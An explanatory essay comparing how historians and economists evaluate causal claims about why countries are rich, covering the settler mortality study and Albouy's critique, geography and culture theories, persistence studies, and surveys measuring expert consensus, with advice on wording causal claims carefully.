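Process tracing may explain why one owner bought machines, but it can't measure how much incomes rise across many countries when courts improve. Economists who study such questions start out suspicious of correlations. Rich countries mostly have secure property rights, and there are several possible explanations for this correlation. Secure property rights may make countries rich, but rich countries can also afford better courts, and an educated population may produce both wealth and good government. The people who score institutions may also rate a country more highly because they know it is rich.

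Economists therefore ask for identification, meaning a reason to think that a comparison isolates the effect of the suspected cause. A randomised experiment provides one, but researchers cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries. The usual substitute is an instrumental variable, something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

Imagine an empire that draws lots to decide which half of its provinces will get trained judges. A century later, the provinces that won the draw score 2 points higher on the quality of their courts, and their incomes are 10 per cent higher. Dividing one difference by the other gives the estimate:

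effect of one point of court quality = 10 per cent ÷ 2 = 5 per cent

This works only if the draw meets several conditions. It must have changed the courts, which economists can confirm from the data. It must be unrelated to other causes of income. This condition would fail if the empire had sent the judges to the provinces with the best soil. And it must affect income only through the courts. If every judge brought a doctor, and better health raised incomes by 4 per cent, the courts account for only 6 of the 10 per cent and the true effect of a point is 3 per cent. Where the effect differs between provinces, economists also assume that winning the draw made no province's courts worse. The estimate is then the average effect in the provinces whose courts the judges improved.

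When an instrument has only a weak effect on the cause, small errors become large ones in the estimate. If the judges had raised court quality by only 0.2 points, a 1 per cent gain caused by the doctors would have added 5 percentage points to the estimated effect of each point of court quality.

Researchers have to learn from the archives whether doctors came with the judges, because the income figures don't show it. Even this technical method therefore depends on historical knowledge. The settler mortality study uses colonists' death rates as its instrument, and critics ask whether the diseases that killed them could have affected incomes in some other way.

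Voth points out a further weakness of country data in discussing culture. Neighbouring countries share much of their heritage, so twenty European countries provide a good deal less information than twenty unrelated ones would.

### What each discipline calls overclaiming

Historians and economists once worked more closely together. Geloso and Glock date the start of the split to *Time on the Cross*, a 1974 book by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. It described slavery as economically dynamic and slaves' health and well-being as better than those of free workers, which outraged many historians. Much of the evidence was statistical and badly presented, and historians felt unable to check it. Many then turned away from numbers altogether.

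Historians commonly object that economists compress centuries into one variable. A study might compare a score for each country's institutions in 1900 with its income today, treating the wars, famines and reforms in between as noise. This comparison can't show when the effect began or how it lasted. Geloso and Glock, who are mostly critical of the historians, agree that some economists have dismissed detailed historical work too readily and made false causal claims because they overlooked ideas, cultures and individuals.

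Economists can reply that the variable is meant to measure one difference, not to sum up a country's past, and that the other differences should roughly average out if the identification is sound. They add that historians make claims about quantities too. Fogel used to challenge students to open an American history textbook at any page and look for words such as "more", "increasingly" or "usually", and he claimed that they always found one. Calling slavery "essential" to industry is also a claim about quantity, because it implies something about how much industry there would have been without slavery.

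Economists complain that no evidence could count against some historical narratives. Voth gives an example from attempts to link the Industrial Revolution to science. Many practical advances came before anyone understood the theory behind them, which should count against the link. But if "science" includes every practical scheme for improving technology, the link becomes true by definition. Historians know this fault well. Fischer cites J. H. Hexter's complaint about a book on Tudor England that counted anyone who seemed to be rising as middle class. Bloch repeats a similar criticism from the sociologist Georg Simmel. A German historian had written that a group of French revolutionaries supported Robespierre while he gave in to their wishes, and broke with him when he seemed too powerful. This explanation assumes that people are grateful for favours and resent being dominated. If the group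 had despised Robespierre for giving in, or been too frightened to break with him, an equally familiar saying about human nature would have explained that instead.

Historians can answer that evidence refutes narratives quite often. C. Vann Woodward argued that racial segregation in the American South was largely a creation of the 1890s and after. Fischer points to later research that found segregation wherever free Black people lived before the Civil War, and concludes that Woodward was wrong in every major part of his argument. The American Historical Association's citation rules exist partly so that other historians can retrace an argument and find its gaps. An economist's assumption that an instrument affects the outcome through only one channel is at least as hard to refute from the data as most narratives.

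The economists have the better case when the dispute is about the size of a cause's effect, because documents about a few mills or plantations, however good, can't show that a cause was essential to an entire economy. The historians are stronger on timing and mechanism, where a single document can overturn an explanation that fits the statistics. The standing prompt, taken as a question about countries today, is mostly about size, so a model that answers it with a vivid story about one place, such as the divided city of Nogales, is offering the wrong kind of evidence even if the story is true.

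### Choosing the verb

Every causal verb a model uses implies one of these standards. The table is a rough guide to what scholars in each discipline would look for first.

| Wording | What a historian needs | What an economist needs |
|---|---|---|
| "is associated with" | seldom used for causes | a correlation |
| "contributed to" | traced steps from cause to outcome | an identified effect in the right direction |
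| "made possible" | a counterfactual in which nothing else would have served | more than an average effect, which can't show necessity |
| "caused" | traced steps, and a case that the outcome was unlikely without it | an identified effect, with the places and period named |

Saying that X "made Y possible" implies that Y could not have happened without X. This is a stronger claim than it sounds, and writers often make it when they want to avoid saying "caused". For example, "coal made the Industrial Revolution possible" is harder to defend than "coal contributed to the Industrial Revolution".

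Economists and historians mean different things by "caused", and the qualifiers should show which meaning applies. An economist's finding needs a phrase such as "on average, across former colonies", while a historian's needs the particular case, such as "in Britain, after 1760". Without these qualifiers, readers will tend to take a finding about an average as an explanation of the country they had in mind. "Inevitable" is best avoided altogether. Carr admitted that he had once called a clash between the Bolsheviks and the Orthodox Church inevitable, and that "extremely probable" would have been wiser.

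Singling out one factor as *the* cause may also involve a moral judgement. *Causation in History* (Cohen, 1987) examines how far moral convictions affect which factor historians call the "real" cause and which they call "mere conditions". "Colonial rule caused the country's poverty" and "colonial rule was one of the conditions of the country's poverty" might rest on the same evidence, but they assign blame differently.

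A cautious model can easily make the mistake of using a weak verb to express doubt. "Culture contributed to British growth" states as fact that culture had some effect, even though "contributed" sounds careful. A model that is unsure whether culture had any effect should write "culture may have contributed". If it is confident that culture mattered but doesn't know how much, it should write "culture contributed, but the size of its effect is uncertain".

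## Institutions, geography and culture: the evidence for each

Each of the three explanations has good evidence for some version of it, but the kind of evidence differs. Economists have tested the institutional explanation mostly with statistics on former colonies, and they dispute the data. Much of the evidence on geography is solid but bears on a different question from the one people usually ask. The cultural explanation draws on rich histories, but until recently there were few tests of it of any kind.

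### From death rates to incomes

North and South Korea shared a climate and a culture before they split, and so did East and West Germany. In each pair, the half with private property and markets prospered while the other stagnated. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, the 2001 study of settler mortality by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, mentions both pairs and calls it obvious, at some level, that institutions matter. But the contrast between central planning and a market economy is extreme, so it gives little idea of what better courts would do for Nigeria.

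"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" estimates the effect of institutions on income in 64 former colonies. It measures institutions with a 0-to-10 index of how safe investors were from having the government seize their property between 1985 and 1995. Each extra point is associated with an income about 1.7 times as high. To estimate the causal effect, the paper uses the death rates that Europeans faced in the colonies as an instrument for institutions.

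They argue that few Europeans settled in colonies where they expected to die. There, the colonial power set up what the authors call an extractive state, which existed to ship wealth home and put few limits on its officials. Where Europeans did settle, they demanded the rights they had at home. In Australia, even former convicts campaigned for jury trials and elected assemblies. On this account, these early institutions outlasted colonial rule and still affect incomes today.

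There is historical evidence for each link. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 1792–93, 72 per cent of its European settlers died. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it judged the death rate too high even for convicts, who were sent to Australia instead. Extractive states could persist after independence because the small elites who took over often found it more profitable to run one than to pay for a better one. Guatemala, for example, kept forced labour until 1945.

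The averages for the 64 countries, grouped into quarters by death rate, show the whole chain. The incomes are converted from the study's logarithms.

| | Lowest mortality | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European share of population, 1900 | 32% | 26% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Limits on the ruler, 1900 (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Safety from seizure, 1985–95 (0 to 10) | 7.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
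| Typical income per person, 1995 | $7,300 | $4,400 | $2,300 | $1,300 |

The values in every row fall from left to right, as the theory predicts, but at different rates. Between the second quarter and the last, safety from seizure hardly changes, yet income drops by more than two-thirds. Two points made in the paper may explain this: a single index captures only part of the institutions that matter, and income today presumably depends on past institutions as well as present ones.

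Their main estimate is that each extra point on the index raises the logarithm of income by 0.94 (standard error 0.16), which multiplies income by about 2.6. Raising Nigeria's institutions (5.6) to the level of Chile's (7.8) could then increase Nigerian income as much as seven-fold in the long run. The actual income gap between the two countries was more than eleven-fold. In an earlier version of *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) estimated that institutions explain about three-quarters of income differences across former colonies. In the abstract of the published version, they reported only "large effects".

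The obvious objection to the estimate is that if malaria killed settlers and still makes countries poor, the method will attribute malaria's effect to institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever caused most of the European deaths but did much less harm to local adults, who had acquired immunity. In Bengal and Madras, local soldiers in British service died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, lower than the rate for British soldiers at home. British soldiers in the same places died at rates between 70 and 170.

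"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" also reports the analysis with different controls and samples. The estimate stayed close to 0.94 with controls for religion, soil or the identity of the coloniser. Dropping the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised it to 1.28, and dropping Africa lowered it to 0.58. These results all support the claim that institutions matter, but they are much less useful for determining how much, because the estimated effect of one point on the index ranges from multiplying income by 1.8 to multiplying it by 3.6. Within Africa alone, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

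### The dispute over the death rates

In a 2012 comment with the same title as the study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, the economist David Albouy checked the sources for the death rates and found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. The original authors had given the other 36 a rate from somewhere else that they judged to have similar diseases.

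Some of these assignments look odd. The authors used three rates from French campaigns in western Mali for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. The rate for Mali itself, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 a year, is an annualized figure from a yellow fever epidemic that killed about half of an expedition in two months. Rates for 16 Latin American countries depend on the deaths of 19 bishops. Since bishops lived more comfortably than soldiers, the authors multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25, a ratio they took from French troops in Mexico. Albouy found that the ratio of soldiers' to bishops' death rates elsewhere ranged from about 1 to nearly 11.

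Borrowing death rates from neighbours also creates a dilemma. If disease varies a lot over short distances, a neighbour's rate is a poor guide. If it varies little, death rates follow climate and region so closely that their effect is hard to separate from geography's.

Albouy also objects that none of the rates come from settlers. Most come from soldiers, some in barracks and some on campaign, where bad water and poor shelter killed many more. A few come from African labourers whom colonial employers had moved to unfamiliar places under harsh conditions. The study used campaign and labourer rates more often for countries that are now poor and badly governed, so the choice of sources may explain part of the link between mortality and bad institutions.

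Albouy then tested how much this matters. The study estimates the effect of institutions on income by dividing mortality's effect on income by mortality's effect on institutions. In the original data, mortality's effect on institutions is −0.61. Removing the 36 borrowed rates barely changes that figure without other controls, but shrinks it when geographical controls are added. Removing the borrowed rates and adjusting for campaigns and labourers brings it to −0.35, with a standard error of 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any answer, so in many of Albouy's versions the range of plausible effects is infinite, and some of the central estimates are absurd. One implies that giving Mexico the property rights of the United States would make it more than 40 times as rich as the United States.

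Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) defend their original study in the same issue of the journal, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. They object that Albouy discards almost 60 per cent of the sample, although doctors, armies and life insurers had recorded a great deal about European deaths in those places. They add that most colonial "campaigns" involved little fighting, and that Albouy misclassified at least ten of them. They also argue that Albouy's preferred results depend largely on Gambia, which combines an extremely high death rate (1,470) with a fairly good score for its institutions. Without Gambia, the original relationship returns even among the remaining 27 countries.

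Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson also propose capping every death rate at 250 per 1,000, because almost anyone deterred from settling by a rate of 1,000 would also have been deterred by 250. With the cap, the estimated effect in the full sample is 0.82, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 1.19. Albouy calls the cap ad hoc because it removes much of the variation within Africa and gives more weight to doubtful contrasts elsewhere, such as that between Argentina and the United States. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson concede that when they control for both continent and latitude, one of their own specifications gives estimates imprecise enough to be a "cause for concern".

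Auer (2007), who was on neither side of the debate, had already tried to avoid relying on the archives by predicting death rates from a geographic model of disease. The paper was titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development: A Solution to the Debate on Settler Mortality Rates*, but the two sides were still exchanging papers five years later.

Both sides accept that West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand. They disagree about the differences between neighbouring countries, which matter because the effects of institutions, climate and culture are hardest to separate when comparing whole regions. The comment therefore does little to weaken the claim that institutions matter, but it casts considerable doubt on the figure of 0.94. Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) surveyed specialists in *Seeking Scientific Consensus* and found no consensus on whether the original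 results hold.

### What else the settlers brought

Another objection would remain even with better data on death rates. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out that settlers could read, knew trades and founded schools. If low mortality led to more settlers, and more settlers led to more education, the study may have measured the effect of education.

Glaeser and colleagues also questioned the index, because a low risk of seizure may reflect a ruler's current choices rather than a rule that would bind the next ruler. Singapore scored well under a government that faced few formal limits. They read the Korean case differently too, because South Korea grew quickly under dictators and became a democracy later. On their account, poor countries often escape poverty through good policies and education, and then improve their political institutions.

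The original study partly addresses this. Adding the share of the population with European ancestry left the estimate for institutions at 0.96, and ancestry itself had no significant effect. But ancestry is a rough stand-in for schooling. In 2014 Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson examined schooling directly, using the historical presence of Protestant missionaries as one of their instruments for it. The effect of institutions held up, while that of schooling shrank to about the size that studies of individual workers suggest. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on missionaries having affected incomes only through education, which is also open to question.

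The settler mortality study is better evidence that European settlement had lasting effects than that property rights explain those effects, because a single instrument can't separate two causes that settlers brought with them at the same time.

### Geography

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) makes a bold case that geography explains why Spaniards conquered the Incas and not the reverse. Eurasia had most of the wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate, and because the continent runs east to west, crops could spread far within a suitable climate. Farming supported dense populations, which developed states, writing, metal tools and resistance to epidemic diseases.

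The theory is hard to improve on as an explanation of that conquest. But Britain and China are both in Eurasia, and both had farming for thousands of years before their incomes diverged. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Diamond ignores institutions and the causes of more recent divergence. Diamond does suggest in an epilogue that Europe's broken coastline kept it politically divided and therefore competitive, but this argument is much more speculative than the one about crops.

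Jeffrey Sachs and several co-authors argue that tropical countries are poor today partly because of their location, since malaria kills children, keeps adults off work and lowers output. In their reply to the settler mortality study, John McArthur and Sachs accepted that institutions matter but found that health and geography matter as well. Acemoglu and colleagues re-ran the comparison and found that only institutions were significant. When they controlled for malaria alone, the estimated effect of institutions fell from 0.94 to 0.69, and malaria had no significant effect.

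They also argue that poverty causes malaria. Rich governments got rid of the disease in Queensland and the Panama Canal Zone. This is a good reason not to treat today's malaria map as a map of natural disadvantage. But their claim that malaria should have little direct effect on output relies on adults' immunity, which children have to survive the disease to acquire. Hoyt Bleakley found in 2010 that people in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico who were born after campaigns against malaria earned more as adults than those who had grown up with it. Acemoglu and Johnson, however, found in 2007 that large gains in life expectancy had not raised income per person. So malaria probably lowers the earnings of people who catch it young, but its effect on national income is still disputed.

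The finding that geography stops mattering once institutions are included in the analysis also depends on the disputed death rates. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates, the geographical controls became more significant. A model that cites the settler mortality study as a refutation of geographical explanations relies on the part of the study that the data problems affect most.

Another argument against geography does not depend on the death rates. In a companion paper, Acemoglu and colleagues compared the prosperity of former colonies today with that of the same places in 1500, using town size and population density as signs of early prosperity. The places that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor, a pattern economists call the "reversal of fortune". Since latitude and soil had not changed, they concluded that a fixed geographic advantage could not explain the reversal.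 Europeans had set up extractive states in the rich, crowded places and settled in the sparsely populated ones.

The reversal is a strong argument against fixed effects of geography, but the value of a location can change. Coal was worth little before steam engines, and heavy northern soils were poor farmland before suitable ploughs. Migration also complicates the argument. Voth reports work by Louis Putterman and David Weil showing that how long a country has had a state predicts its income today. The prediction improves when researchers trace the ancestors of the present population, so that most Australians count as descendants of people who lived in Europe in 1500. In 2014, Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Putterman applied the same correction to the reversal and found that fortunes had reversed for places but persisted for peoples. This suggests that migrants carried something with them,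 possibly institutions, education or culture.

In making the case for geography, Pomeranz argues that China's Yangzi Delta and north-western Europe were both running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. In his account, Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its centres of industry, and because the Americas supplied sugar, timber and slave-grown cotton that would otherwise have needed millions of acres at home. China's main coalfields were in the north, far from the Delta.

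Broadberry objects that the revisionists did not generally base their claims of parity on systematic data, and the income estimates put the divergence a century earlier than Pomeranz first did. This weakens Pomeranz's original dating more than his argument about coal and colonies. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda tested the role of coal more directly by examining which English counties industrialised. According to Voth's summary, closeness to coal did not predict employment in textiles, the leading industry, but a supply of skilled mechanics did. Coal could still have mattered to Britain as a whole even if it didn't determine which counties got the cotton mills. Voth also cites some evidence that wealth from Caribbean slavery sped up British growth, which makes that wealth a contributing cause rather than a necessary one.

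### Culture

Max Weber argued that Protestantism, and Calvinism above all, encouraged capitalism by teaching people to treat hard work and thrift as religious duties. In some places, including Prussia, Protestant areas were more developed than Catholic ones, but Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann traced the Prussian gap to literacy, because Protestants learned to read in order to study the Bible. Voth notes that most research on Weber's thesis finds no direct effect of religion. The thesis also looked weaker after growth took off in Catholic Europe, soon after Weber wrote, and later in East Asia. The part of the argument that survives is about schooling, which is closer to Glaeser's position than to Weber's.

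Mokyr makes the strongest case for culture as a cause of the Industrial Revolution. In *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment* (2024), he says institutions were necessary but not sufficient. He argues that secure property and open markets produce growth through trade and specialisation, but that this growth eventually runs into diminishing returns. Sustained growth needs a steady supply of new "useful knowledge", which includes engineering and craft skill as well as science. Mokyr objects that North, Acemoglu and Robinson assumed inventions would follow automatically once the incentives were right.

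On this account, the knowledge came from a part of the Enlightenment that Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. Its members believed that material progress was possible and that studying nature would bring it about. They wanted researchers to work on practical problems and the results to be cheap and easy to find, which explains the period's enthusiasm for encyclopedias and scientific societies. These ideas spread across Europe, but Britain led because it also had excellent craftsmen, coal, good coastal transport and a Parliament that could create new institutions. Mokyr's explanation therefore includes institutions and geography, and uses culture to explain why anyone was inventing things.

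Some tests support parts of this. French towns with more eighteenth-century subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* had adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. A study of 173,000 works printed between 1500 and 1900 found that the language of progress grew most in practical books. But Voth also points to archival work suggesting that most businessmen in the English Midlands enjoyed science as entertainment. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who did combine science with industry, look increasingly unusual as historians read more of the records.

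Deirdre McCloskey emphasizes values instead of knowledge. People in north-western Europe had looked down on merchants in an aristocratic age, but after 1500 they began to admire them for their prudence and hard work. McCloskey argues that this change must have mattered because capital and education grew far too little to account for a more than ten-fold rise in income per person. This is an argument by elimination, and the growth that capital and education leave unexplained could be due to values or to Mokyr's useful knowledge. The Italian city republics and German trading cities also admired these virtues, but neither industrialised first.

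Claims like these also imply that other societies, such as China, lacked the values or habits in question, so they need evidence about those societies. Voth counted the pages that mention places or concepts from outside Europe in several well-known books. They make up 11 per cent of McCloskey's 2007 book, 6 per cent of Mokyr's 2009 book on Britain, and 34 per cent of Mokyr's 2016 book on Europe. Page counts are a crude measure of how much evidence a book offers.

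Claims about family structure are easier to test. The medieval Church gradually widened its ban on cousin marriage, and by the eleventh century even sixth cousins could not marry. Clans weakened as a result, and people had to deal more with strangers. A master craftsman could take the best apprentice, while in China clans restricted the choice to relatives. Women in north-western Europe also married late, often in their mid to late twenties after years of paid work, and new couples set up their own homes. Families had fewer children, so higher wages did not simply lead to a larger and equally poor population.

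These customs varied from region to region and began long before industry did, so researchers can compare places. But a ban complete by the eleventh century doesn't explain why growth took off in the eighteenth, so it can be at most part of the background.

Voth also raises the possibility that schools, armies and churches had trained Europeans to obey and keep time, and that factories depended on this. By 1910 one English textile worker did the work of four or five in China, India, Greece or Japan on almost identical machines. Discipline is one explanation, and Voth points out that poor nutrition in India and China could be another.

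Voth gives four general reasons why culture is hard to test. Cultural traits tend to occur together, neighbouring countries share them, their effects are indirect, and they usually change slowly, so there is seldom a sharp before and after. To illustrate the indirect effects, a fall in the price of coal makes a steam engine more profitable at once, whereas trust or curiosity affects the same engine through many other things. A lack of statistical support therefore counts against a cultural explanation less than it would against a claim about prices, and the difficulty of testing such an explanation doesn't make it less likely to be true.

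### Can events centuries ago explain incomes now?

The settler mortality study helped to popularize persistence studies, which link a distant event to differences between places today. Voth cites several. Parts of Spain where the Inquisition was active now have less trust, less education and lower output. Areas of Europe that had more Cistercian monasteries in the Middle Ages place a higher value on work. One paper found that regions with more solar eclipses are more developed, supposedly because eclipses made people curious, but Britain had few eclipses and the Amazon had many, which doesn't fit that pattern.

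Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many such findings could be coincidences that arise because nearby places resemble each other in almost everything. If income declines gradually from north-west to south-east, any other variable with a similar slope will appear to predict it, even if the two are unconnected. Standard methods treat each place as separate evidence and so greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Kelly took more than two dozen studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with random noise that was similar in neighbouring places. The noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the historical variable had.

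Defenders of the method can reply that the remedy is better statistics, and that a failed test shows only that the evidence is weak. Some designs are also much less exposed to the problem. Melissa Dell and colleagues compared Vietnamese villages on either side of an old border and found more cooperation and higher living standards where a centralised state had once ruled. Because villages a few miles apart share a climate and most of their later history, a finding of this kind deserves more confidence than a correlation across a continent, although it explains less about why whole countries are rich.

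In 2021, Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp made a different criticism that applies directly to the settler mortality study. Suppose low mortality gave one colony courts that were 4 points better than another's in 1900. The gap has since narrowed to 2 points, and the first country is now 40 per cent richer. The usual method divides 40 by 2 and reports an effect of 20 per cent per point. But the country had a larger advantage for much of the century, and dividing by the original 4 gives only 10 per cent. When Casey and Klemp corrected for this in the data on former colonies, they still found a long-run effect of institutions, but it was smaller than earlier estimates. This is a serious reason to doubt the size of those estimates.

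### Two prizes

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the 2024 economics prize for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Mokyr won half of the 2025 prize for identifying the conditions needed for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of growth in which new products displace old ones.

A prize is good evidence that a committee of economists considers a body of work important, but much weaker evidence for any particular number in it. The 2024 award came twelve years after the exchange with Albouy and added no death rates to the data. Economists who disagree can also share a prize, as Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller did in 2013, with Lars Peter Hansen. Fama was known for arguing that financial markets price assets efficiently, and Shiller for arguing that they often don't. A model that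 writes "Nobel-winning research shows" should therefore check which claim the research supports.

### Claims sorted by level

Much of the apparent conflict in this evidence comes from judging a broad claim, a mechanism and an estimate together. The specialists surveyed by Buchner and colleagues distinguished between them, agreeing very strongly that institutions matter for development but agreeing little on the link from settler mortality or on the empirical results. The table separates the claim, mechanism and estimate for all three explanations, and its ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

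| Level | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Institutions matter for development | Strong: divided countries, many correlations and wide agreement among specialists |
| Broad | Geography matters for development | Strong for the origins of farming and for where Europeans settled; less clear for incomes today |
| Broad | Culture matters for development | Moderate: plausible, but hard to separate from institutions and schooling |
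| Comparison | Institutions explain more of today's income gaps than geography or culture | Disputed: much of the evidence depends on the settler mortality data |
| Mechanism | Colonies that were deadly for Europeans got worse institutions, which lasted | Partial: good historical examples, weak data on differences between neighbours |
| Mechanism | Malaria keeps tropical countries poor | Partial: it harms people who catch it as children, but the effect on national income is disputed |
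| Mechanism | Coal and colonies put Britain ahead of China | Plausible as contributions; nobody has shown that either was necessary |
| Mechanism | The Enlightenment's useful knowledge drove invention | Plausible: some local tests support it, but comparisons outside Europe are thin |
| Mechanism | Protestant belief made people work and save more | Weak: literacy explains the Prussian evidence better |
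| Estimate | One more point of safety from seizure multiplies income by about 2.6 | Weak: the figure changes with the sample, the death rates and the method |
| Estimate | Institutions explain three-quarters of income differences across former colonies | Weak: it has the same data problems, and it describes one group of countries at one date |

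## How far experts disagree, and how that is measured

Whether experts agree depends on which claim we ask about, as the dispute over settler mortality shows. It also depends on who we count as an expert, when we ask, and how much agreement we call a consensus.

### What counts as a consensus

Buchner and colleagues take consensus to mean that expert opinion has largely converged, with one view dominant and few people far from it, though some may dissent. They call a weaker form of agreement a prevailing interpretation, which requires only that opinion has converged in one direction. Dispersion is the spread of opinions, and an average doesn't show it. Suppose ten experts rate how convincing a study is from 0 to 100. The average is 60 if all of them answer 60, but it is also 60 if six answer 100 and four answer 0, even though the experts are then sharply divided and none of them gave a rating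 near 60.

The most explicit rules for deciding from survey answers whether experts agree come from surveys of the American Economic Association's members, which economists have repeated roughly once a decade since 1976. In the latest round, reported in *Consensus among economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) sent 46 propositions to about 8,100 members, and about 22 per cent replied. Respondents could agree, agree with provisos, or disagree.

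One proposition attributes growing income inequality in the United States "primarily" to the benefits and pressures of a global economy. Like the claim that institutions mattered most, it ranks one cause above the others. Of those who answered, 64.1 per cent disagreed, 25.4 per cent agreed with provisos and 10.5 per cent agreed outright.

The survey applies three tests to a vote like this. The first uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

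*E* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of respondents giving each answer. Dividing *E* by its largest possible value, about 1.585 for three answers, gives an index that runs from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). The second test is whether chance could easily have produced the vote if economists were in fact evenly split. The third is whether there is a two-thirds majority, counting "agree with provisos" as agreement.

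| Test | Threshold | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy index | 0.80 or less | 1.25 ÷ 1.585 = 0.79 | Yes |
| Even split | Chance is an unlikely explanation | Far too uneven for chance | Yes |
| Majority | 67% on one side | 64% disagree | No |

Passing two tests earns the label "substantial consensus". Passing all three would make it "strong", and passing one "moderate".

These labels are less reliable than they sound. With more than a thousand respondents, almost any vote passes the second test, and 45 of the 46 propositions did. Random answers would pass the third test, because about a third of economists would disagree, a third would agree and a third would agree with provisos, which adds up to 67 per cent agreement. In 1990, the vote on a proposition about the harm done by trade deficits split almost evenly, at 33.3, 36.9 and 29.8 per cent, and still counted as a moderate consensus.

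*Alternative consensus measures*, an online appendix to the survey, calls the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary (but consistent)". Their consistency makes them useful for comparing decades. The appendix also reports a simpler measure, the average share of respondents who gave the modal vote, or most common answer. Across the 37 propositions that appeared in both of the last two rounds, this share was 51 per cent in 2011 and 56 per cent in 2020. On a typical proposition, then, more than four in ten economists gave a different answer. A model describing such a vote would do better to give the percentages than the label.

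### The settler mortality dispute

Buchner and colleagues surveyed specialists to find out whether they had come to agree about the settler mortality study in the twelve years since Albouy and the original authors argued over the death rates. They invited 3,022 people who had cited the study, Albouy's comment or the authors' reply, or who had written or cited closely related work. Of these, 309 (10.2 per cent) took part, and another 43 joined through the mailing lists of two academic networks, for a total of 352. Most were economists, many of them senior and widely cited. The survey closed on 9 May 2024, five months before the study's authors won the Nobel.

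Participants first said how well they knew each paper and how convincing they found it. They then read short, neutral summaries of all three, rated the main arguments, and gave a final verdict on a scale from −10 (full agreement with the original authors) to +10 (full agreement with Albouy). Of the 347 who gave a verdict, 38 per cent leaned towards the original authors, 51 per cent towards Albouy, and 11 per cent were neutral. The average was 0.76, a slight lean towards Albouy, and the answers were spread across the whole scale. Buchner and colleagues conclude that there is no prevailing interpretation, let alone a consensus.

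Agreement that institutions matter for development was still very high. The two results are compatible because Albouy criticised the death rates, not the theory. A model's answer would therefore misreport the survey if it described economists as split over whether institutions matter. It would also be wrong to describe them as accepting the study's proof, although the Nobel committee credited the laureates with "solid evidence for a causal effect".

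Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and the survey's authors admit they cannot rule out that critics of the study were keener to answer. If 12 per cent of Albouy's supporters replied and 9 per cent of the original authors' supporters did, the two camps would be about equally large among those invited. A difference that small is plausible, so the lean towards Albouy doesn't mean much. But if four in five of those invited who took a side really favoured the original authors, Albouy's supporters would have to have been more than five times as likely to reply to produce these results. The finding that specialists are divided is therefore much more reliable than the finding about which side has more support.

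Looking only at better-informed participants doesn't settle the dispute either. Participants who knew Albouy's comment well tended to side with Albouy, and those who knew the reply well tended to side with the reply. People who had published in the top five journals of their field were less convinced by the original study, while people with many citations seemed less convinced by Albouy's conclusion, though these estimates are imprecise.

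Survey participants also guessed how the others would rate the three papers, and their guesses came close to the actual shares. So specialists who disagreed about the study were fairly accurate about the state of scholarship.

### Who counts as an expert

The experts in that survey were mostly economists. Whaples (1995), in *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?*, compared economists with historians by sending 40 propositions about American history to 178 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association. Ninety were economists and 88 were historians, classified by doctorate or department, and 48 per cent replied. One proposition was that New Deal policies, taken as a whole, had lengthened and deepened the Great Depression.

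| | Agree | Agree with provisos | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists** | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| **Historians** | 6% | 21% | 74% |

Whaples defines a consensus against a proposition as at least two-thirds disagreeing with it. By this rule, the historians had a consensus against the claim that the New Deal prolonged the Depression, while the economists were almost evenly split. A model could truthfully tell one person that experts reject the claim and another that experts are divided on it, depending on which group it cites.

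Economists and historians disagreed even more about whether economic competition among whites had helped to protect Black southerners from racial coercion after the Civil War. Two-thirds of the economists agreed that it had, at least with provisos, compared with only 22 per cent of the historians. Whaples attributes the difference to economists' greater faith in competitive markets. If he is right, the two groups brought different expectations to the same records, and more records might not settle the disagreement.

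On other questions, the two groups mostly agreed. More than nine in ten of each rejected the idea that slavery was economically moribund on the eve of the Civil War. Two decades after *Time on the Cross* outraged many historians, most also accepted, often with provisos, its claim that slave agriculture was more efficient than free farming in the South. But historians who join the Economic History Association are presumably more at ease with economic methods than most of their colleagues, so the survey may understate how much the two professions disagree.

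The samples were also small. The percentages imply that about 34 historians answered the New Deal question and 25 of them disagreed. If three of those 25 had answered differently, Whaples's rule would not have counted the historians as having a consensus. The result is good evidence that the two groups differed, but weaker evidence that historians had crossed any particular threshold. It is also more than thirty years old.

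### How confident the experts are

A panel run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center asks prominent economists to vote and to rate their confidence in that vote from 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul compared models with the expert opinions of the American panel, then called the IGM panel. Its members come from a handful of elite universities, so they represent an influential part of the profession but not all of it.

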